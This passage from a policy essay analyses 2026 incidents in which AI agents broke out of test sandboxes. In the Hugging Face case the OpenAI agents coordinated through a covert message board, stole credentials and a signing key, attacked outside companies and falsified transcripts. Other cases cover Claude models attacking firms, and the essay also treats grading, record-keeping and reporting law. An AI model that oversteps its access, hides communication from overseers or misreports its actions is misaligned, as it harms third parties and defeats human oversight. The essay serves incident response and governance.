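| June 27 | A security tool detected port probing inside the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Artifactory failed under heavy agent activity; responders then found that an intruder had gained administrator control | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it; tests resumed on July 7 |
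| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | It asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders of the response eight days later did not. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the team's theory that day was very different from what the company knows now. When WIRED asked why staff who knew had not told Stuckey and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

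OpenAI has acknowledged that agents' behavior does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, which may largely explain why the signs of this incident were hard to interpret. Port probing is unremarkable during a test in which agents are supposed to hack something. A crashed service looks like an infrastructure problem, and an intruder with administrator rights looks like the result of a software flaw. OpenAI reported a flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on July 6. Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but none accounted for agents in separate sandboxes working together.

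Stopping the test on June 27 might only have postponed the attack, if OpenAI had later restarted the same model on the same impossible tasks. The restart on July 7 looks like the worse mistake, because by then responders knew that someone or something had taken control of a service the agents relied on. The responders closed the holes they had found, but the agents were back on the internet early on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. On July 13 the agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that six days later another internal model found the key among files the agents had left behind and used it to create a new credential.

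The on-call staff had presumably seen plenty of alerts that came to nothing, and they could not know which one would matter. But it would have helped to have a modest rule that nobody restarts a test after a security incident until someone has read transcripts from the runs involved. On June 26, an agent that had just gained administrator access wrote, "Try create user/admin, change ourselves," and a person who read that would not have mistaken the problem for an ordinary outage.

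A shared incident log would also have helped. If the internal team had entered what it saw in May under "Artifactory", the responders on June 27 and July 5 could have found the entry by searching for that word. OpenAI is now writing a protocol that lists the behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and specifies who can decide to pause or end a test. Staff will also need somewhere to report strange things that the protocol doesn't list.

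### Grading incidents

A developer that logs everything needs a way to bring the worst cases to senior staff first. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It grades each case for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

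Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the cases within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deceptiveness by how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

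Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it.

Two scales are better than one because the problems call for different responses. Better sandboxes may be enough if an agent openly exceeds its permissions, but if it hides what it did, staff also have to check what else they have missed. The table applies METR's definitions to four events from 2026, with a column for harm. These grades are illustrative and not METR's own.

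| Event | Overreach | Deceptiveness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file (May 12) | Low | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company it recognizes as real | High | None found | User data taken, records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | High if it knew the internet was real, otherwise lower | None found | 15 systems ran the package; one company's database breached |
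| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | High | High, because agents tried to pass off cheated answers as genuine | Private code and credentials taken |

Harm needs its own column because METR's two scales measure conduct. An agent that deletes a customer's database through an honest misunderstanding would score low on both scales, but the customer would still want an urgent response.

The note from May 12 ranks lowest on every measure, although it was the first post on a message board that agents later used to organize an attack. Developers grading by severity alone would have overlooked it. They should therefore also record whether they have seen a behavior before, and send new kinds of behavior to a specialist even when they did no damage.

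METR's definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", which is hard to apply to the Mythos 5 case because the model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic itself should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

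An incident's first severity grade should rest on observable facts, such as which systems the agent entered and what it took. Investigators can add a judgment about what the agent knew once they have tested it. The log should keep the original grade next to the revised one, so that later readers can see whether the company's first grades tend to be too low.

### What public collections miss

METR's catalogue also shows how strongly a collection of incidents depends on its sources. METR found 18 of the cases in its own evaluations, and companies shared two with it anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may appear so often because the company publishes more about their misbehavior, rather than because they behave worse. METR cautions that there could be much more severe incidents that companies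 did not report or did not catch. It also left out many milder cases, since its evaluations alone produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

Broader collections depend largely on the press. Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event into a single entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to find relevant news articles worldwide and group them by event. Automation lets the OECD cover far more news, but human editors are probably better at recognizing when two differently worded articles describe the same event.

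Both collections are useful for harms that people can see, such as a deepfake scam or a robotaxi crash. Neither could have listed Anthropic's break-ins before July 30, because nobody had reported them publicly. Several months of incidents then became public in one day, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a jump at the end of July, even though the earliest of those break-ins dated from April. The collections also leave out most near misses, which rarely make the news. A developer's internal log can include near misses and record how many runs took place, which a count of news stories can't show.

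### Records to keep

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. Developers have to collect much of this before an incident, because they may be unable to reconstruct it afterward.

An activity log should record the agent's instructions, its chain of thought, and each action and its result, all with timestamps, and it should be possible to match the log with network records. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs would probably have been the easier place to start, since any connection from a supposedly sealed sandbox to the open internet is suspicious, whatever the model wrote about it. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research noted that agents may alter records of their own activity. Developers should therefore keep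 copies where agents can't change them.

System documentation covers the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it, which safeguards were off and how the sandbox was set up. The sandbox setup needs particular care when another company builds the test. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. If both companies had checked a written record of the intended network settings before each test, they might have discovered the misunderstanding.

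Access means investigators can run the model again. Anthropic could test Mythos 5's claims about a simulation only because it still had both the transcript and the model. Keeping a model that has attacked other companies is risky, so OpenAI moved the versions involved in the Hugging Face attack to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

For tools, the developer should record the software version, the permissions and the credentials that each agent received. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential. Investigators could not tell from Artifactory's log alone which agent was responsible for an entry under that credential, and would have to use transcripts and timing to work it out. A separate credential for each run would make the agent much easier to identify and let staff cut off one agent without interrupting the rest.

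Those records show what an agent did. To explain why the company let it continue, investigators also need records of the company's decisions, including who saw each alert, what they concluded and who approved a restart. A two-line note from the on-call staff on June 27 explaining why they let the test run would help investigators now, and might have led someone to question those reasons at the time.

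The developer also has to decide how long to keep its records. Full transcripts take up a lot of storage, and customer transcripts raise privacy concerns that internal test transcripts mostly do not. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of tests run without normal safeguards for several years, and ordinary customer records for much less time. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so deleting test transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it.

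## Deciding whether the law requires a report

Once a developer has found an incident, its lawyers may have only a few days to decide whether the developer must report it to a government. The rules that matter most to frontier developers are the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. As of December 2026, only the California and EU rules are in force.

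| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Critical safety incident, same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
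| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Contents of first report | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities |
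| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential material |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

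### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Otherwise it has 15 days to report the incident, and the report can be a few sentences long. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have sent California its own account. However, the state has to review only the reports that developers send.

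New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to copy California's 15-day reporting deadline. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders got it shortened to 72 hours and extended the reporting duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes both changes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same 72-hour deadline. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

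In all three states the fines apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it.

Federal law has not displaced these rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but this did not change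 the state duties.

If the federal government creates a reporting system, each state can let developers comply with it instead of the state's own, provided the federal system is at least about as strict. Illinois adds the demanding condition that the federal system must also require independent audits.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved,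 and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

The first report leaves out the root-cause analysis. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A final report is due within 60 days after that, and it must explain what the model did, what contributed to it and which safeguards failed. It must also describe any related patterns, which can include data on near misses.

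The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A company that doesn't sign still has to report serious incidents, but without fixed deadlines.

### The Hugging Face case under state law

The states' shared definition of a critical safety incident has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Two of these cover death or bodily injury, one when it results from theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the other when it results from loss of control of a model. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

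OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and there is no sign that they caused close to a billion dollars in damage, so none of these three categories applies. The thresholds are high for a duty that a company can meet with a few sentences. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody got hurt, the law would not require the company to report the theft. Summaries of the law can make the injury requirement easy to miss. The outline in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, for example, gives "loss of control" as an example of a reportable incident without adding that it must cause death or injury.

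The fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack is reportable only if it meets every part of this test. Arnold and Llerena examined each part in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

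They found the evidence of deception ambiguous. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, but perhaps they had just used every means available, and outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The case for deception became much stronger in August, when METR and Redwood reported that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI could still argue that these agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, which isn't obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". But staff also read transcripts to find out what an agent did, so falsifying them probably counts.

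The attack probably also happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym tests hacking, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that greater hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties. One could reasonably argue that the attack still qualifies, because the laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents at Hugging Face did both. But the laws don't specify the baseline for an "increase". METR had already warned in May that agents inside AI companies plausibly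 had the means and motive to operate without approval, so OpenAI could say that the attack confirmed a known risk and did not increase it. Under that reading, companies that already believe their models are more dangerous would have less to report.

A duty to report can be unlikely even when most of its conditions probably hold, because the law requires all of them at once. Suppose a lawyer sees an 80% chance that a court would find deception, a 90% chance that it would find the attack fell outside the test's design, and a 30% chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If these findings are independent, the chance of all three is about 22%. The numbers are invented, but a careful lawyer could easily reach a similar answer, and California officials said that the incident fell below their threshold.

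Anthropic's most troubling incident is even further from the definition. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognized as real, took user data and deleted records, but Anthropic reported no attempt to deceive Anthropic itself. Without deception or physical injury, none of the four categories applies, so a model can knowingly attack outsiders without creating a duty to report as long as it doesn't deceive its developer.

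### The same facts under EU law

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can meet this definition without involving deception or a catastrophe.

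An agent that leaves its sandbox to attack another company has almost certainly malfunctioned. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) counts any function "not performing as intended" as a malfunction. The guidance concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, but it interprets the same definition.

The harm is less clear. Hugging Face lost private code and credentials, which may or may not be serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, they may also have caused a breach of data protection law. The code of practice supports a duty to report, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. However, the code states that the Act's definitions prevail, so a break-in that isn't a serious incident under the Act doesn't become one because the code sets a deadline. Still, a company that signed the code would struggle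 to explain why it accepted a deadline for reporting cyberattacks if it never had to report them.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these models. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell one of the two models in the attack, a research model. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The code treats a version with its safeguards off as part of the same model, so turning off the cyber filters would not have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol. If the research model had acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would be much weaker.

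OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the EU AI Act required it, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch's view seems more convincing, because the code was evidently meant to cover events like a cyberattack on another company. But the duty to report is fragile, because it depends on whether one of the models went on sale a day earlier.

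The Commission treated the incident as within its authority. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The duty to report was already a year old, but the Office could use its enforcement powers only from August 2, after the break-ins.

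A later case shows how much the meaning of "serious" matters. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may have violated the Act or interpreted it defensibly. The AI Office could settle many such questions by publishing examples of incidents that do and don't count as serious.

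### A duty that depends on the answer

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the state laws is that they are circular. Incident reports are supposed to help officials find out whether a model deceived its developer and whether the public is in more danger, but under the state definition, a company often has to know those things before it is required to report.

At Hugging Face, the best outside evidence of deception came from METR and Redwood's report, published 37 days after OpenAI identified its own agents. A 15-day deadline counted from that identification would have expired on August 4. But the 15 days might never have begun, because they run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and a company that has not established deception has arguably not discovered one. A company could therefore avoid the duty to report altogether by ending its investigation early.

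New York and Illinois reduce this problem, because a company there must report once it has facts that support a reasonable belief. But it still needs a reasonable belief about every part of the definition, including the increase in catastrophic risk. The laws also don't specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board on June 27, but the leaders of the July response did not. If any employee's knowledge counts, 72 hours could pass before anyone in charge understands what has happened. If only executives' knowledge counts, a company benefits from keeping them uninformed. New York's new office could settle this in its rules, for example by starting the 72 hours when an employee responsible for security or safety learns the facts.

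The EU's code deals with uncertainty better. A company reports once it has a reasonable suspicion, states which facts are missing and adds them in later updates. This largely removes the circularity about causes, but it is still unclear which harms are serious enough to require a report.

### Proposals for better triggers

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary.

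The table applies the current rules and this proposal to four events. The EU column assumes that the model is on the market.

| Event | State definition | EU Act and code | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Arguably not | Probably | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 openly attacks a company it recognizes as real | No | Probably | Yes |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Probably | Yes |
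| An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared service | No | No | Perhaps, as unexpected behavior |

The word "unexpected" helps the law cover new kinds of behavior, but it works poorly as the only test because a company could avoid reporting by claiming it had expected the behavior. A better rule would also list a few observable events that must be reported, such as an agent entering an outside computer without permission. The break-ins of 2026 would then count regardless of what anyone had expected.

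Arnold and Llerena also want the laws to focus more on models that the public can't use. For incidents, this change matters more in Europe than in the United States, where the state laws already apply to a frontier model whether or not the developer has released it. California's reports must also state whether an incident involved internal use. The EU should say explicitly that its rules cover unreleased models, since its exclusion for research and testing could otherwise exempt some of the most serious incidents.

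### What happens after the first notice

When fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first and a full report later. The state laws currently require only the simple notice. A report on the Hugging Face incident could have been complete with just the date, a mention of deception and two sentences saying that agents had left a test and entered another company's systems. It would have alerted officials, but they could not have judged from it whether the same thing might happen again.

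A full report should answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena collected after the attack. They cover how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to detect and stop the agents, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and what it would change before restarting. OpenAI answered many of these questions voluntarily in August but did not publish the agents' instructions. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell whether the task pushed the agents toward cheating or whether they would also behave this way under ordinary instructions.

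Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to write rules, because legislators can't predict which details will matter or which incidents will become routine. New York comes closest to this, since its office can consider additional reporting requirements, including information that companies must provide after a critical safety incident. California's emergency office has explicit power only to write rules that recognize equivalent federal requirements. Another California agency must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Those definitions include "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident", so the Legislature would have to correct the latter on its own initiative.

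Officials also need a way to get more information when a report lacks detail. The state laws require them to review incident reports but give them no specific power to demand transcripts or question staff. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office can request information and obtain access to models. It could therefore follow up when it found companies' voluntary documents inadequate. Giving state agencies a similar power, limited to incidents that a company has reported or should have reported, would probably help more than adding fields to the form.

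### A national reporting system

A federal system could replace the separate state reports with a single report. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub and estimated its cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report harms and events that might plausibly lead to harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and does not punish companies, would run the hub, much as NASA runs the confidential reporting system for pilots.

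The hub's form would allow a lot of detail but require little, and reporters could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff. Companies that agreed to share redacted versions of their reports with other contributors would get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. This design makes sense for near misses, which companies otherwise have little reason to disclose. It would also let a small developer learn from an incident at a large one without waiting for a public announcement.

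A voluntary hub would do little to get a report from a company that wants to keep an incident quiet. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. This suggests that the companies had not settled in advance what they would report to governments. A company without a public framework may still have been prepared for an incident. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that it had formal response plans with thresholds for escalation. Congress could pair the hub with a short list of incidents that companies must report, written to meet the states' conditions for accepting federal reports.

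### The case against broad duties

Broad reporting duties take time when a company has the least to spare, because the engineers who can explain an attack are usually the same ones trying to stop it. Reporting under several separate laws adds to the work. If all four sets of rules had applied to Hugging Face and the reporting periods had all started on July 20, reports would have been due in New York and Illinois on July 23, in the EU on July 25 and in California on August 4.

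This is a good argument against long early reports but a weak one against short notices. The three states ask for almost identical information, so one page could cover all three, and the EU's first report doesn't have to fully explain the cause. Arnold and Llerena add that many incidents, including ones like Hugging Face, don't need a rapid response from the authorities and could have longer deadlines. That seems right for the full report, but a quick notice would still have been valuable here because officials could have asked other developers to check their tests for similar escapes.

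A broad duty could also produce too many trivial reports. Agents cheat on tests and try forbidden connections so often that, if every case required its own report, a small state office would soon stop reading them carefully. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymize reports, and would let agencies drop types of incident once they are well understood. The EU's code already lets a company cover several similar incidents in one report if they occur close together. A regulator could collect quarterly totals for common forms of cheating and require individual reports only when agents reach outside systems.

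The most serious objection is that reporting duties, like duties to publish test results, may discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it searched its own records. If every discovery brings a deadline, a possible fine and questions from an attorney general, a company may choose to search less. A reporting duty triggered by reasonable belief has the same problem, because a company that doesn't read its transcripts won't learn the facts that would give it that belief.

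The state laws reduce the fear somewhat, since they fine companies for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But they do little to make companies look for incidents. The EU's code goes further by requiring companies to keep track of serious incidents and to review outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. Lawmakers could also require a minimum search of the company's own records, such as checking network logs after every test run without normal safeguards. They could reduce or waive fines for late reports when a company finds an old incident through its own search and reports it promptly. A company that searched thoroughly would then be in a better legal position than one that chose not to look.

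## Telling victims, authorities and the public what happened

After a serious incident, a developer has to do more than report to a regulator. The organizations its model attacked need to know which passwords to change, other developers need to check their own tests, and the public will want an explanation. These messages don't all depend on the same evidence. A victim can act on a list of stolen passwords the same day, even though it may take weeks to work out why an agent stole them.

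### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, for example about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority about an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is containing an event and recovering from it.

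The Forum warns that companies will share less information with one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It also warns against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the capacity to respond.

OpenAI did all three after the Hugging Face attack. It responded by shutting down its tests, reported the attack to the EU, and shared information by telling JFrog about the flaws in Artifactory. But the Forum mentions affected parties only as participants in the response, and it does not discuss what a company should tell the public.

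### What a company needs to know at each step

The table lists the steps in a sensible order, though some will overlap. Each step generally requires more certainty than the one before.

| Step | What the company has to know first | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | That something is wrong | OpenAI began stopping its tests about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert |
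| Warn those affected | Who may be at risk and what they can do about it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on July 20 |
| Tell the authorities | The basic facts | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16 |
| Publish a first notice | Which facts are firm and which are not | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Correct the notice | What it got wrong or left out | OpenAI on July 28, Hugging Face on July 29 |
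| Publish a full report | The extent of the harm and its causes | OpenAI on August 26 |

Waiting for certainty before stopping an agent can give it time to do more damage. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. Some of the delay was hard to avoid, because responders first had to work out which test had set off the alert. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by type, which should shorten such delays.

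Stopping an agent also requires finding every copy of the model. OpenAI reported that most of the research model's family had been shut down by July 23, but it found another version still running on July 29.

A warning to victims can be useful long before a company understands the incident, and in this case it led OpenAI to an explanation sooner than waiting would have. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the same outside account in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident.

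Companies have a legal reason to wait before they say more in public, because any sentence in an early notice could become evidence. In August Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the federal computer-crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a lab. OpenAI had outside lawyers working on its response and hired CrowdStrike to assist them. This arrangement can help a company keep experts' findings confidential in a lawsuit. Dates and the names of affected systems are usually safer to publish early than claims about motive, and victims need those details more.

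### From the first notice to the full report

Hugging Face published its notice three days after the agents' last recorded action. It wrote that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it had found no tampering with public models. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

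Hugging Face admitted that it did not know which model had attacked it, but it suggested only a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open model without restrictions. The attack came from a developer's own models, which were running with reduced safeguards in a test. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Readers would reasonably have suspected that a hostile hacker was behind the agent.

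The next day, OpenAI admitted that the attack came from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. It titled the statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes the two companies sound like joint victims. OpenAI did not say when the attack took place, how many machines the agents had entered or how long it had taken to notice.

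OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. The link to Hugging Face came out in the next day's conversation. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the break-in by itself.

Hugging Face's technical timeline followed on July 27. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. The timeline described the two flaws that had let the agents in, so other companies could check for similar ones. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions had failed. An engineer at Hugging Face said the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The timeline also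 named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that had refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack.

OpenAI added seven points to its statement on July 28. It named Artifactory as the service the agents had exploited, and disclosed that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It also wrote that "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." This was literally accurate but misled Forlini, a careful reporter, who took it to mean that OpenAI had never intended to release any of the models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on sale on July 9, so its release was no longer "upcoming". OpenAI confirmed in August that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had run code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset.

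Early reports suggested that the agents had broken into Modal, the cloud computing company where they had their base. On July 29 Hugging Face also had to correct its post, clarifying that they had exploited an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Forlini called this a quiet update. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its statement, which is better practice because people who read the earlier version can see what changed.

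OpenAI staff first publicly described the agents' message board on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. On July 20, responders had disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for the board. They may not have understood then what they had found, but OpenAI also left the board out of its July 28 update. The omission was important because defending against hundreds of cooperating agents is a different problem from defending against one clever agent. Willison's timeline, drawn from the talk, begins on May 7, two months before the attack.

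The 37-page report of August 26 added the most information. In it, OpenAI distinguished the roles of its two models, counted the Hugging Face machines the models had entered and disclosed the warnings it had missed. It also described attacks on its own research systems that were unrelated to Hugging Face. For example, agents had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory with one they controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had run it. The report's timeline starts on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, more than two weeks before Willison's timeline begins.

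OpenAI worded its report more cautiously than the blog post it published the same day. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should have". Forlini criticized the report for containing no code and none of the agents' messages, unlike Hugging Face's timeline. That criticism of the report is fair, but the blog post quotes about twenty passages from the agents' messages and reasoning.

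The two companies' accounts were more informative together than either was alone. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, while OpenAI could see how they left the sandbox and what they wrote in their reasoning. But the accounts were not independent, because Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's statement to describe the escape and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Their early agreement that the agents' goal was to get the test solutions was therefore weak evidence, as METR and Redwood's findings later showed.

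The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published separate accounts of an incident in the institute's testing in July 2026. Separate accounts are most useful if the tester and the developer each write from their own records before seeing the other's draft. Readers can then learn something from the points of agreement and ask about any differences.

### A checklist for a full account

A full incident report should cover the nine items in the table. The marks apply to OpenAI's technical report and blog post of August 26 taken together.

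| Item | What readers need | What OpenAI provided | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and safeguards | Which models took part, what each did and which protections were off | Each model's role and the missing protections, but not how it had reduced the models' refusals | Mostly complete |
| Instructions | The text the agents received | Nothing | Missing |
| Timeline | Dated events from the first sign to containment | Dozens of events, timed to the minute | Complete |
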